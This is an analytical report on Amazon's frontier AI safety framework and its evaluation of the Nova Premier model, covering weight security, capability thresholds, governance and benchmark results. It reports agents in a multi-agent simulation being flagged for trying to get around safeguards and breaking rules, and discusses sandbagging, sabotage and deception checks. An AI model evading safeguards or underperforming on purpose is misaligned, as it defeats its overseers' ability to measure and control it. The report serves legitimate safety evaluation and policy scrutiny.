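Safety measures are much less useful if someone steals the weights, so Amazon promises to protect the weights and guardrails of any model that crosses a threshold. Its examples are again measures it already uses. Amazon trains models in isolated networks and records the traffic in and out. It encrypts the stored data and intermediate copies of a model. Engineers can access these only if they belong to an approved group, use a company-managed computer, and prove their identity with a physical security key.

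An engineer's stolen password won't work without the physical key, and a copied disk is unreadable without the encryption keys, which Amazon keeps in a separate service. An employee with proper access is harder to stop, so Amazon relies on background checks, small permission groups and software that looks for unusual patterns of access.

Appendix A lists sixteen such practices across the company. For example, Amazon allows only screened staff into its data centres and keeps the access records for at least ten years. It designed Nitro, the system that runs AWS's servers, so that nobody, including its own operators, can log in to it. It uses mathematical proofs to check that some critical software, such as encryption code, does what its designers specified. It also runs decoy systems that attract attackers and record their methods.

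Appendix A gives a strong account of security in general. Many of the practices are specific enough for an auditor to check, and Amazon says outside reviewers have confirmed the Nitro design. But the appendix contains little about AI models until its last item, and Amazon calls these practices "the baseline for more advanced security approaches". It does not describe those approaches, which it says it is developing for when it expects models to reach the thresholds.

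Amazon also does not tie a defined level of security to any threshold. It does not say whether a model that crosses the CBRN threshold must be protected against criminal gangs, a corrupt employee or a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind, for comparison, recommends a numbered security level for each of its main thresholds. Amazon could name the attackers that its security should withstand without revealing how it would stop them. It has reason not to publish a detailed plan, which would help attackers, and because it stores data for banks and governments, its security may already exceed what some developers promise for their most dangerous models.

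### Against the Seoul commitments

Under the Seoul text published by the UK government, each company was to provide thresholds, a way of testing for them and a process for when a model reaches one. Amazon provides all three. It consulted at least one outside organization, METR, which it thanks for comments during the drafting, but it does not mention advice from any government on where to set the thresholds. Amazon gives only the definitions and a sentence or two on each danger, instead of the promised reasons and examples.

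The framework sets one threshold for each danger, with no higher threshold that would require stronger safeguards. A model that helps a beginner make a known poison and one that helps a laboratory invent a new plague could therefore fall into the same category. However, a single threshold is simpler to apply and leaves less room for argument about how to classify a model. The Seoul commitments don't require more than one, and California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI, says only that thresholds "may" have several tiers.

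Amazon sets no numerical trigger either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, also published in February 2025, explains why developers avoid numbers. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of accidents and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable records for frontier AI. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, so a small model might have dangerous abilities and still fall below the limit. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, though they can fail to account for how people will use a model after release.

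That is a fair argument against putting a number on the whole risk, but a weaker one for giving no figures at all. Amazon could have published the score on a named test at which it would start an uplift study, and changed it when the test became out of date. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on its own test. That figure is easy to check, but it measures how often a model refuses more than how much it could help. The risk of false reassurance from a bad number is a better argument for Amazon's caution.

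The signatories also promised to monitor how close a model is to a threshold. Amazon tests during training, which should give it some warning, but it sets no safety margin below its thresholds. A margin would be hard to set while nobody knows how a benchmark score translates into real danger, and a wide one would slow the release of many harmless models. Without a margin, the framework relies on Amazon to notice when a model comes close to a threshold and act on it, as it did with Nova 2 Lite's radiological results.

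The framework bars only public deployment. METR's comparison of twelve policies lists Amazon among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. A total halt would prevent Amazon from making a dangerous model safer, because Amazon has to run the model internally to test it and train it further to teach it to refuse. But Amazon could have allowed safety work and restricted everything else. California's law calls on large developers to describe how they review risks before they use a frontier model extensively inside the company. METR also considered internal use when it assessed Nova 2 Lite for automated research, and obtained information on the longest possible delay between internal use and public release. The framework also switches between "deploy" and "publicly deploy", so it is unclear whether Amazon could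 offer a model over the threshold to a few selected customers.

Finally, once a model crosses a threshold, almost everything depends on the word "appropriate". Amazon will apply "appropriate safeguards", and will release the model if they "appropriately mitigate" the risk. Two honest assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether Amazon had kept this promise. An image generator needs different filters from a coding assistant, and a fixed list of safeguards could soon be out of date. But the companies agreed at Seoul that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a similar standard for safeguards would have been useful. Amazon could, for instance, have said how long a skilled red team must fail to get past a safeguard before it counts as adequate.

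## Who decides under the framework, and who is told

If Amazon's testers find that a new model crosses one of the three thresholds, they must report it to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. Amazon's "senior leadership" must then approve the safeguards before the company can release the model. The framework describes this process in one bullet point on its fifth page, so the requirements depend heavily on how one reads a few words.

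### From the testers to a decision

The invented model helps 38 of 50 beginners complete a synthesis about as hard as making a chemical weapon, and the testers send this result to the three recipients. The development team, which works for the senior vice president, has to apply safeguards. Senior leadership reviews the plan for those safeguards and how Amazon will measure whether they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. After testers have tried to get past the finished safeguards, senior leadership also reviews the findings "as part of a go/no-go decision".

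Executives look at the model twice, which helps because they will hear if a promising plan they approved has failed. They also have to consider how Amazon will measure success. If they settle on a measure before the tests, nobody can pick a more flattering one afterwards, but Amazon requires their approval only before deployment.

It is less clear who these executives are. Amazon writes that the testers will report a crossing to "Amazon senior leadership", and the next sentence directs the report to the three recipients. Perhaps those three are the senior leadership, in which case the executive whose team built the model is one of three people who approve its release. Or the term may cover a wider group that includes the chief executive. Amazon assigns the report to offices instead of named people, which is sensible because executives leave, but "senior leadership" doesn't specify which offices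 it covers.

Suppose the red teamers now extract the dangerous instructions in 10 of 500 attempts, all with the same trick. The senior vice president argues that a 2% failure rate is low and that engineers can block the trick after launch. The security chief wants to hold the model back. Amazon gives no rule for settling this. It doesn't require the executives to be unanimous, and it doesn't name anyone to break a tie. Its promise not to release a model without appropriate safeguards doesn't settle the dispute either, because the two executives disagree about whether the safeguards are appropriate. The decision would presumably go to the chief executive.

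The framework gives testers a duty to report but no power to block the launch. There is a reasonable case for this, since testers know what a model can do but may know less about who will use it and how. It would still be useful to let them attach a written objection that the decision-makers must read. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, has a similar provision. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, and the company asks other staff to look for weak methods and missing evidence. Their comments go to the chief executive with the report, and afterwards to the board.

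### Results below a threshold

The framework requires an evaluation to be reported upwards only if it "exceeds" a threshold, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold before the security chief is sure to hear about it. Amazon doesn't say which person or team makes that judgment. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards for a model that "meets or exceeds" a threshold, but the difference in wording is probably loose drafting.

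This matters most for close calls. Amazon doesn't define "reliably", so honest assessors could disagree about the earlier version of the invented model, with which 22% of beginners succeeded. A tester would have to alert all three recipients after placing it above the threshold, but none of them after placing it below. The incentives also favor finding no crossing, since that lets the launch go ahead, while finding one starts a review by senior executives and perhaps a delay.

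Amazon promises that staff will review the results of all frontier evaluations "during launch processes", so somebody besides the testers should see a result that falls just short of a threshold. It doesn't say who will do this review, or whether they will see the raw results or only the conclusion.

Krishna and six colleagues judged Nova Premier, the first model that Amazon publicly evaluated under the framework, to be "safe for public release". They sign as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI", which doesn't show whether they report to the executive in charge of Nova, so their independence is unclear. In its answers to the OECD, Amazon described work by two outside groups, Nemesys Insights on weapons and METR on automated AI research, as "independent verification". But the framework doesn't require an outside opinion before Amazon concludes that a model is below a threshold.

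Other developers have had difficulty making such negative findings. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5. Less depends on the yes-or-no judgement under that policy, because a model just below the threshold still gets a written risk analysis.

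Amazon could get some of the same benefit with little effort. Its appendix on security lists "when in doubt, escalate" among the principles that guide its staff, but the framework doesn't connect that principle to threshold evaluations. If Amazon applied it there, the 22% model would go to the three recipients however the tester interpreted "reliably".

### The executive in charge of the model

The senior vice president who receives the report is responsible for the model's success. Competitors may be about to launch, customers may be waiting, and withholding the model would set back the executive's own team. Even an honest executive in that position could be too quick to accept that a filter works.

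The executive needs to know because the engineers who must build the safeguards work in the executive's team. This is a problem only if the executive also has a say in whether those safeguards are good enough. Amazon would probably answer that the security chief and the lawyers get the report at the same time, so the executive can't bury it. That is a real protection, but how much more the security chief and lawyers can do depends on their powers and on whether they know enough about the danger in question.

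The security chief's side of the company seems to have more power. According to the appendix, one of Amazon's central security teams reviews every software or AI project for security and safety, and the project has to pass. If this is accurate, people outside the development team can stop a project, which is more power than the testers have. But Amazon describes these teams' work as things like checking designs, modelling threats and trying to break into systems. Reviewers doing this work could find a way to steal the model's weights, but they probably wouldn't learn that the model can coach a beginner through making a nerve agent unless they also studied the results of the chemistry tests. The security chief is therefore better placed to challenge a judgement about hacking than one about biology.

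Lawyers are a different sort of check because they act for Amazon, not for the public, and advise it on what it could be liable for. They can object to breaking a public promise because the company risks accusations of misleading its customers or investors. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. If Amazon is such a developer and relies on this framework to satisfy the law, its lawyers could object that a release would be illegal, which is much harder for an executive to dismiss.

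A company can also address its legal duties in a separate document. OpenAI did so in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the baseline requirements of the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said its older safety policy remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires.

Sending the report to lawyers also has a drawback, because it may help a company claim legal privilege over discussions with them and so make it harder for a court or regulator to find out later what the executives knew.

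### Compared with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have given more detail than Amazon about who decides. The entries for Anthropic come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026. The entries for OpenAI come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks.

| | Amazon | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "Senior leadership" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI Leadership, which approves or rejects recommendations |
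| Who reviews inside the company | The model's senior vice president, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel receive reports of crossings | Staff comment on a draft risk report, and at least 200 employees get the final version unredacted | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards |
| Role of the board | None given | Receives each decision and sometimes has to approve it | A board committee oversees the decisions |
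| Outside review | Experts test models, but nobody audits decisions | A yearly check of procedure, and reviews of risk reports in some cases | Experts beyond the company inform the work |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a designated member of staff who carries out the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, and settles questions of interpretation. Amazon has no named equivalent. Having a single officer makes it clear who made a decision if something goes wrong, but it also means that the same person interprets the rules and applies them. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because its chief executive also wants to sell models.

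At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger given what other developers have already released. It is good to require approval here because this argument leads to risk creep. Amazon's wording also leaves room for the argument, but Amazon's executives could rely on it without telling the board or anyone else.

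Telling a board committee when a model crosses a threshold would take very little of its time, since crossings ought to be rare, and would put the matter before directors who don't run the Nova team. Amazon might object that its board oversees a huge retail and cloud business and can't follow the testing of every model, which is a fair objection for routine launches.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group also approves the threat models, which describe how someone could use a capability to cause severe harm. The group therefore has some influence over which capabilities the company looks for and what it does when it finds one. OpenAI's leaders can still reject the group's recommendations.

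These arrangements may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for hacking. The same month, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a dispute over whether the company still had a team for this work. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained. Outsiders could ask about the team because they knew it existed. Amazon's framework does not give the name, size or place in the company of the team that tests models against its thresholds, so nobody could tell from the framework if Amazon moved those testers to other work.

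Some other developers have similar gaps. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies it compared, including Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's, so having a governance section doesn't set a company apart. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute described the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as fuller than before, but criticized them for sometimes lacking clear decision authority and "genuinely independent audits".

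### What the public learns

Amazon promises to publish information about a frontier model's safety and security evaluation in connection with the model's launch, for instance in a Service Card. It doesn't promise to publish the results or say how close the model came to a threshold. A paragraph stating that Amazon had run its tests would arguably satisfy the promise. For Nova Premier, Amazon published a paper on the evaluation, which is far more than the promise requires.

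Because the promise is tied to a launch, it doesn't cover models that Amazon finds too dangerous to release or uses only internally. Automated AI research would probably begin with internal use. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) than those Anthropic has already analysed in public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also covers the containment of models during research and the monitoring of their internal use.

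Amazon doesn't promise to announce publicly that a model has crossed a threshold either. There is a decent argument for keeping this from the public, since news that a company has a model able to teach weapon-making would attract thieves, but that argument doesn't apply to a confidential warning to the government. At Seoul, the companies agreed to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the information they couldn't publish. In the framework, Amazon mentions collaborating with governments on threats and sharing findings in forums that agencies organise, but it doesn't commit to telling any official that a model has crossed a threshold.

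Some customers may learn more than the public does. Amazon told the OECD that it gives business customers "more detailed information about our risk management practices" through direct communications and support channels. It didn't say whether that information includes test results.

After release, a university chemist might show that a Nova model can do something dangerous that the testers thought it couldn't. Amazon says it has procedures to escalate, validate and resolve reported incidents, and these would presumably cover the chemist's finding. But the framework's reporting duty covers only evaluations, and Amazon promises to retest a released model only before a major update. It sets no threshold for withdrawing a model from customers.

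Amazon also promises to review the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. The framework doesn't say who must approve changes, and Amazon doesn't commit to announcing when it has completed a review. If the text stays the same for two years, readers can't tell whether Amazon reviewed it and found no need for changes or didn't review it at all. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version with a record of the changes. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. A company that revises its policy often can loosen rules that have become inconvenient, but a published record lets outsiders see when it does.

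### Breaches, and the staff who report them

Amazon's governance programme should let its own employees see whether teams follow the framework. But Amazon offers no outside audit of its compliance and has no stated process for admitting a breach.

In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. Its failings included finishing one set of evaluations three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal in every case. These failings are small, and a company that assesses itself can choose which ones to disclose, but outsiders at least learned how the rules had worked in practice. Under the current policy, Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, though the reviewers don't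 judge whether its decisions were right. A full outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

Employees are the most likely to notice a breach. A tester at Amazon might see a colleague rewrite a result to keep it under a threshold, or learn that a model had launched before the safeguards evaluation was complete. The framework includes no channel for reporting this and no protection from retaliation. The closest it comes is the "see something, say something" and "no blame" principles in the appendix, which Amazon presents as part of its security culture. Employment law or Amazon's general policies may still protect the tester.

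Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients include at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board on reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Amazon could adopt most of this without revealing anything about its models. These protections would be particularly useful in a company where the testers' reports go to the executive whose product they are testing.

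## April to July 2025: the evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon first publicly applied the framework to Nova Premier, its most capable model at the time. It judged Premier to be below all three Critical Capability Thresholds and released it on 30 April 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks*, 2025). The evidence for that judgement is much better on automated research than on biological weapons, where an outside firm found that Premier already had one of the abilities needed to cross the threshold.

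Premier accepts text, images and video, and can process a document of more than 400 pages at once. Customers can also use it as a "teacher" by training a smaller, cheaper Nova model on its answers.

On launch day, Amazon (2025) published a technical report that gave the tests, the assessors and its conclusion for each danger, but no scores. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) published the scores in July in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. In each field, Amazon first ran automated benchmarks comparing Premier with the older Nova Pro, then brought in human experts.

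### Biology and chemistry on paper

Two of the four weapons benchmarks come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapon-making, such as handling pathogens. Its makers filtered out sensitive information before publishing the set. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 0.25.

The other two benchmarks test whether a model can rescue a failing experiment. For ProtocolQA, the question-writers took published laboratory procedures, put one mistake into each, and asked which correction would make the procedure work again. BioLP-bench also uses faulty procedures, but the model has to find and correct the mistake in its own words, and another AI model marks the answer. The scores are the share of questions each model got right:

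| Benchmark | Questions | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| BioLP-bench | 800 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Krishna and colleagues call Premier's gains over Pro on WMDP "modest but reliable", but they give no margins of error. In its launch report, Amazon approximated the 95% margin on scores like these as 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of questions. By this formula, the margin on Premier's score is about two points either way on WMDP-Bio and 4.6 points on WMDP-Chem. Premier leads Pro by two points on WMDP-Bio and three on WMDP-Chem, so both gains could be due to chance.

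The gains on the laboratory procedures are less likely to be due to chance. Premier's lead of 14 points on ProtocolQA is a little more than chance would usually produce with 108 questions, and its lead on BioLP-bench is well beyond the margin of error, although the formula understates that margin because the 800 questions come from only 11 procedures. Gains on these tests are also more worrying, because a beginner with a recipe still needs someone to explain why it isn't working, and the CBRN threshold requires interactive instruction of that kind.

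Krishna and colleagues write that Premier cut "execution-order errors by roughly one-third" on ProtocolQA. Its overall error rate fell by less, from 66% to 52%, or about a fifth. They also note that Premier's WMDP scores are typical of frontier models, which they say generally score between 40% and 90% on tests of hazardous knowledge. Almost any competent model would fall within that range, so the comparison offers little reassurance.

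A fifth result appeared only in the later evaluation of Nova 2 Lite. There, Krishna and colleagues reported that Premier scored 30% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Nova Pro scored 15%, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. Premier's written answers were therefore better than the average expert's on this test, which bears directly on the threshold's condition of "expert-level" instruction. It's unclear whether Amazon had this score when it released Premier.

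### The 120 questions

Nemesys Insights, the firm that had run the earlier exercises on stolen nuclear material, then carried out what it called an exploratory analysis. It chose 120 prompts, 60 on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent. It left out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP, since Premier might have learned the answers in training. Three specialists scored each response blind, from 0 to 10, for accuracy, completeness and safety.

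Premier refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 prompts directly. Experts had tagged 44 of those as "Definitely Should Not Respond", which Krishna and colleagues report as a "61% false-negative rate".

They don't say what the 61% is a share of. It can't be the 78 direct answers, because 44 is only 56% of 78. But 44 is 61% of 72, so the experts had presumably put about 72 of the 120 prompts in the forbidden group. The rest follows by subtraction:

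| | Definitely should not answer | Other prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 44 | 34 | 78 |
| Refused or partly deflected | 28 | 14 | 42 |
| All | 72 | 48 | 120 |

If this reconstruction is right, Premier refused 39% of the prompts that experts judged clearly out of bounds and 29% of the others. With so few prompts, the ten-point gap could be due to chance. Premier's safety training had taught it to refuse some biology questions, but it was not very good at identifying the dangerous ones.

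The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Their average safety risk was 4.2, where lower is safer. Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely" displayed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

That phrase does not mean the study found that Premier fell short of the threshold. Accurate answers are necessary for expert-level coaching, but the threshold also requires that the model help a non-expert materially more than public sources do, and that the non-expert be able to make and deploy a weapon reliably. Nemesys's study, as Krishna and colleagues describe it, did not test those conditions.

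The completeness score is the best evidence in Premier's favour. An answer that leaves out a third of what matters may be useless to a beginner, who doesn't know what is missing. But the specialists seem to have scored single responses rather than conversations, and a beginner can ask follow-up questions. Premier might have supplied the missing information when asked again, or it might have been unable to.

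Amazon also published no pass mark for Nemesys's test, so nobody outside the company can tell what result would have crossed the threshold. Krishna and colleagues write that the definition of each threshold "is based on results from evaluations", by which they probably mean that the evaluations are used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold that Amazon had already defined. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that Amazon set the threshold after seeing the scores.

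### An uplift study without a control group

Amazon's framework describes uplift studies as controlled trials, but in Nemesys's study, specialists only marked Premier's answers. No participants attempted tasks, either with or without the model.

Krishna and colleagues are fairly careful about this. They put "uplift" in quotation marks when they introduce the human studies, call Nemesys's questions "uplift indicator" prompts, describe the analysis as limited, and promise that later rounds will be more rigorous. Amazon was less careful in the launch report, where it said that "red teaming protocols and uplift studies" with Nemesys had shown that Premier was below the CBRN threshold, and that releasing it "does not pose an elevated security risk". A reader could not tell from this that the firm had found an ability necessary for crossing the threshold.

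Unless Nemesys ran a controlled trial that Amazon didn't publish, nobody measured how much Premier adds to a search engine, which is what "material uplift" means. A biology student could have spent an hour searching the web for answers to each of the same 120 prompts, and the specialists could have marked those answers without knowing their source. If the student's answers also scored 8.7 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness, Premier would add speed and convenience but little else. If they scored 4, Premier would look much more dangerous. This comparison would have been weaker than a trial with beginners in a laboratory, but it would have cost little and provided a baseline for Nemesys's scores.

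All 120 prompts were about biology. Amazon also worked with outside specialists on chemical, nuclear and biological dangers:

- The Gomes Group, the chemistry laboratory that had tested the first Nova models, looked for weaknesses involving chemical synonyms. A model might, for example, refuse a question about a chemical under its common name but answer when the user gives another name for it.
- Nemesys explored threats to nuclear facilities, including sabotage by an insider, a cyberattack and an armed theft of plutonium.
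- Deloitte tested scientific knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon.

Amazon listed these as part of its ordinary red teaming, separately from the framework's evaluations, and gave no results. The only published evidence that Premier was below the threshold for chemical weapons is therefore one multiple-choice score, and there is hardly any for radiological and nuclear weapons.

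### Hacking

Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on tests of computer security knowledge but did no better on practical hacking puzzles. Krishna and colleagues measured knowledge with public question sets on subjects such as types of software flaw and the investigation of network attacks. They tested practical skill with forty capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed program or website and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

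Krishna and colleagues report "a clear improvement" for Premier on the question sets, but no increase in risk over Pro on the challenges. They don't state the solve rates in the text, but they plot both models on a chart whose scale ends at 0.20, so neither can have solved many more than eight of the forty challenges.

A test of forty challenges, each worth 2.5 percentage points, can't detect a moderate improvement. If a model solves 15% of them, Amazon's formula gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so Premier could have been noticeably better than Pro without the scores showing it. The results are much stronger evidence that both models were poor at the puzzles than that Premier was no better than Pro.

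Krishna and colleagues also describe six of Premier's attempts in detail. In the simplest, it recognised the problem, ran the right tools and recovered the flag without human help. In the other five, it generally worked out a sensible plan but did not finish. In one of these, Amazon's content filters stopped it before it produced a working attack. They attribute several of the other failures to caution from Premier's safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

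This explanation weakens their conclusion. They infer from the solve rate that Premier's extra knowledge "did not translate into a higher capacity to execute real-world attacks". But if Premier stopped because of its safety training, the solve rate measures how often that training let it finish an attack, and its capacity remains unknown. An attacker who found a way around the training might get much more help from the model. If Premier stopped because it couldn't continue, the low score is evidence of safety, but the praise for its caution is misplaced.

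The second reading seems more likely, because Premier also made good plans and then submitted work that failed on harmless engineering tasks, where safety training gave it no reason to hold back. Testing it with the safeguards removed would have been a better way to find out.

Amazon's own cybersecurity teams did the expert testing, in two exercises. In one, they tried to get Premier to help them develop malware that security software would not detect. In the other, they gave it code from open-source projects from before developers had fixed certain flaws, and tested whether it could find serious ones by itself. This last task closely resembles one of the capabilities the threshold describes, discovering new and valuable vulnerabilities.

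The published result is mostly about the guardrails. When the conversation moved to advanced ways of avoiding detection, Premier deflected the requests or the filters activated. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many flaws Premier found in the open-source code. The teams concluded that Premier met the safety requirements for this threshold.

No outside reviewer checked the conclusion that Amazon's security staff reached about hacking, though they are presumably very good at this work, since they defend one of the largest computer networks in the world. Krishna and colleagues name Nemesys as the independent reviewer for CBRN weapons and METR for automated research, but name no one for hacking. In the launch report, Amazon also mentioned uplift studies by an internal security team but did not describe the participants or results.

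### Research without people

Premier was far from able to replace Amazon's researchers. Krishna and colleagues tested it on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks, and describe three of them at length. In each task, the model gets unfinished code, a goal and limited computing power, then works by itself, editing the code and checking its score.

In the first, someone had deliberately damaged the part of a language model that turns words into numbers, and Premier had to restore the model's performance. Premier compared the damaged model with a clean one and used error messages to work out the model's size, for example correcting its guess of 12 layers to 13. But the repaired model crashed when the scoring program tried to load it, so Premier got no score.

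In the second, Premier had to make a training script run faster without changing the resulting model. It identified several reasonable changes, such as processing more examples at once and dropping an unnecessary check. It also ran into problems with memory and mismatched settings, and Krishna and colleagues don't report that it produced a faster script that passed.

Premier did best on the third task, which was to rebuild, using only a short list of permitted operations, a model that fills in missing words. Its first version crashed because the names of the stored parameters no longer matched. Premier printed the list of names, worked out the order of the layers and, after two more rounds of corrections, produced a version that ran and received a score. That version's loss, a measure of error, was about 7.84. On the usual definition, this means the rebuilt model was as uncertain as if it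 were choosing among roughly 2,500 equally likely words (e^7.84). Krishna and colleagues describe this as stable performance in line with the starting model.

"Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework" often describes the model's failures as "opportunities" for improvement, which makes Premier sound more capable than it was. In a safety evaluation, these failures are reassuring because they suggest that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

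Amazon also ran 100 rounds of a simulation it had built. In each round, one AI agent invented a scenario in a field such as cybersecurity or data science, and several copies of Premier worked together or competed to reach a research goal. Each copy had its own role, access to realistic software tools and only part of the information. Other AI models then scored the copies' behaviour from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe), checking for unsafe use of tools, attempts to get around safeguards and disregard for the rules of the exercise.

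| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with flagged behaviour | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Scenarios with at least one flag | 33% | 56% |

The increase from 33 scenarios to 56 is too large to be due to chance. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier can handle more complex interactions and is therefore more likely to do something under pressure that a judge would flag. They add that, on review, none of the behaviour crossed the framework's thresholds.

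That is true, but it would have been hard for any of this behaviour to cross a threshold. A model crosses the AI R&D threshold if it can do all the work of human researchers, and whether an agent follows rules doesn't show whether it can do that work. The simulation mostly measured misbehaviour, for which the framework has no threshold. Amazon was right to look for it, since agents that break rules would be a serious problem once they could do research unaided. But the number of flagged agents nearly doubled, which deserved some explanation, and Krishna and colleagues give no examples of what the agents had done.

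### METR's review

METR examined full transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and logs from the simulation. After removing errors caused by the surrounding software, it rescored Premier's submissions by hand and confirmed that every one either didn't work or performed materially worse than the reference solutions. This judgement is blunter and more useful than Amazon's own description of the tasks.

METR also looked for signs that refusals were hiding Premier's real ability on these tasks and found none. It thought more runs would almost certainly strengthen the result, and that better prompts or a little further training would be unlikely to change it. It searched the simulation logs for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception or cheating on the measure of success, and found none. It concluded that Premier had not crossed the threshold and advised Amazon to test again periodically as the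 model changed.

All of this comes from Amazon's summary. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its evaluation reports, including ones on Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5 from about the two months before Premier's launch, but none on Nova Premier. METR does confirm that it has worked with Amazon, which it lists with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as partners in piloting risk assessments. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, so it had no fee to lose by disagreeing with Amazon, though it does use free access to the companies' models.

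Krishna and colleagues call METR and Nemesys "independent auditors". METR had earlier said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. An auditor would normally decide what to inspect, but Krishna and colleagues say Amazon sent METR "representative logs and outputs", so Amazon apparently chose what was representative.

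METR's role is better understood as a second opinion on Amazon's evidence. A second opinion can still correct a wrong score or expose a flaw in a test, and METR exposed such a flaw when it noticed that Amazon had left its filters running.

### Tests with the filters on

METR saw that Amazon's policy filters were active during the simulations. It recommended repeating some of the probes on a version of Premier with the safeguards disabled, to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could. Krishna and colleagues mention this recommendation but don't report any repeated tests.

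In its framework, Amazon promises both a maximal capability evaluation and a safeguards evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a maximal capability evaluation takes place before a developer adds guardrails. Amazon later told the OECD, in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* answers, that it evaluates Nova models with "maximal capability assessments". Krishna and colleagues, however, don't label any of Premier's tests as either kind. They say the CBRN tests aim to ensure that Premier "does not provide actionable instructions", which concerns safeguards.

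Mixing the two can mislead a developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can answer 90 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, but its safeguards stop 70 of those answers. Testers who leave the safeguards on will see 20 correct answers and may decide that the model knows little, although an attacker who gets around the safeguards will get all 90.

A test with safeguards on therefore shows the least that a model can do. A bad result is still alarming, but a good one doesn't prove that the ability is missing. Premier's tests differ a great deal in how much this weakens them:

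- On RE-Bench, METR found no sign of refusals, so the low scores probably reflect Premier's real ability.
- In at least one of the hacking challenges, a filter stopped Premier before it could finish. The internal security teams' results also depend heavily on filters and refusals.
- In Nemesys's test, Premier withheld a full answer to 42 of the 120 questions. The accuracy of 8.7 comes from the other 78, and nobody can tell from it how well Premier would have answered the 42.

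Amazon could have treated the same results as a test of safeguards, but the biology results would then look poor. Premier directly answered 44 of about 72 questions (61%) that experts said it should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless write that outside reviewers considered Premier safe to release "under the current mitigation stack", meaning its trained refusals, content filters and monitoring. They don't say whether the filters, which are separate from the model, were running when Nemesys asked its questions. If they weren't, customers would have had a layer of protection that the test lacked, and 61% would overstate how often such questions were answered in practice.

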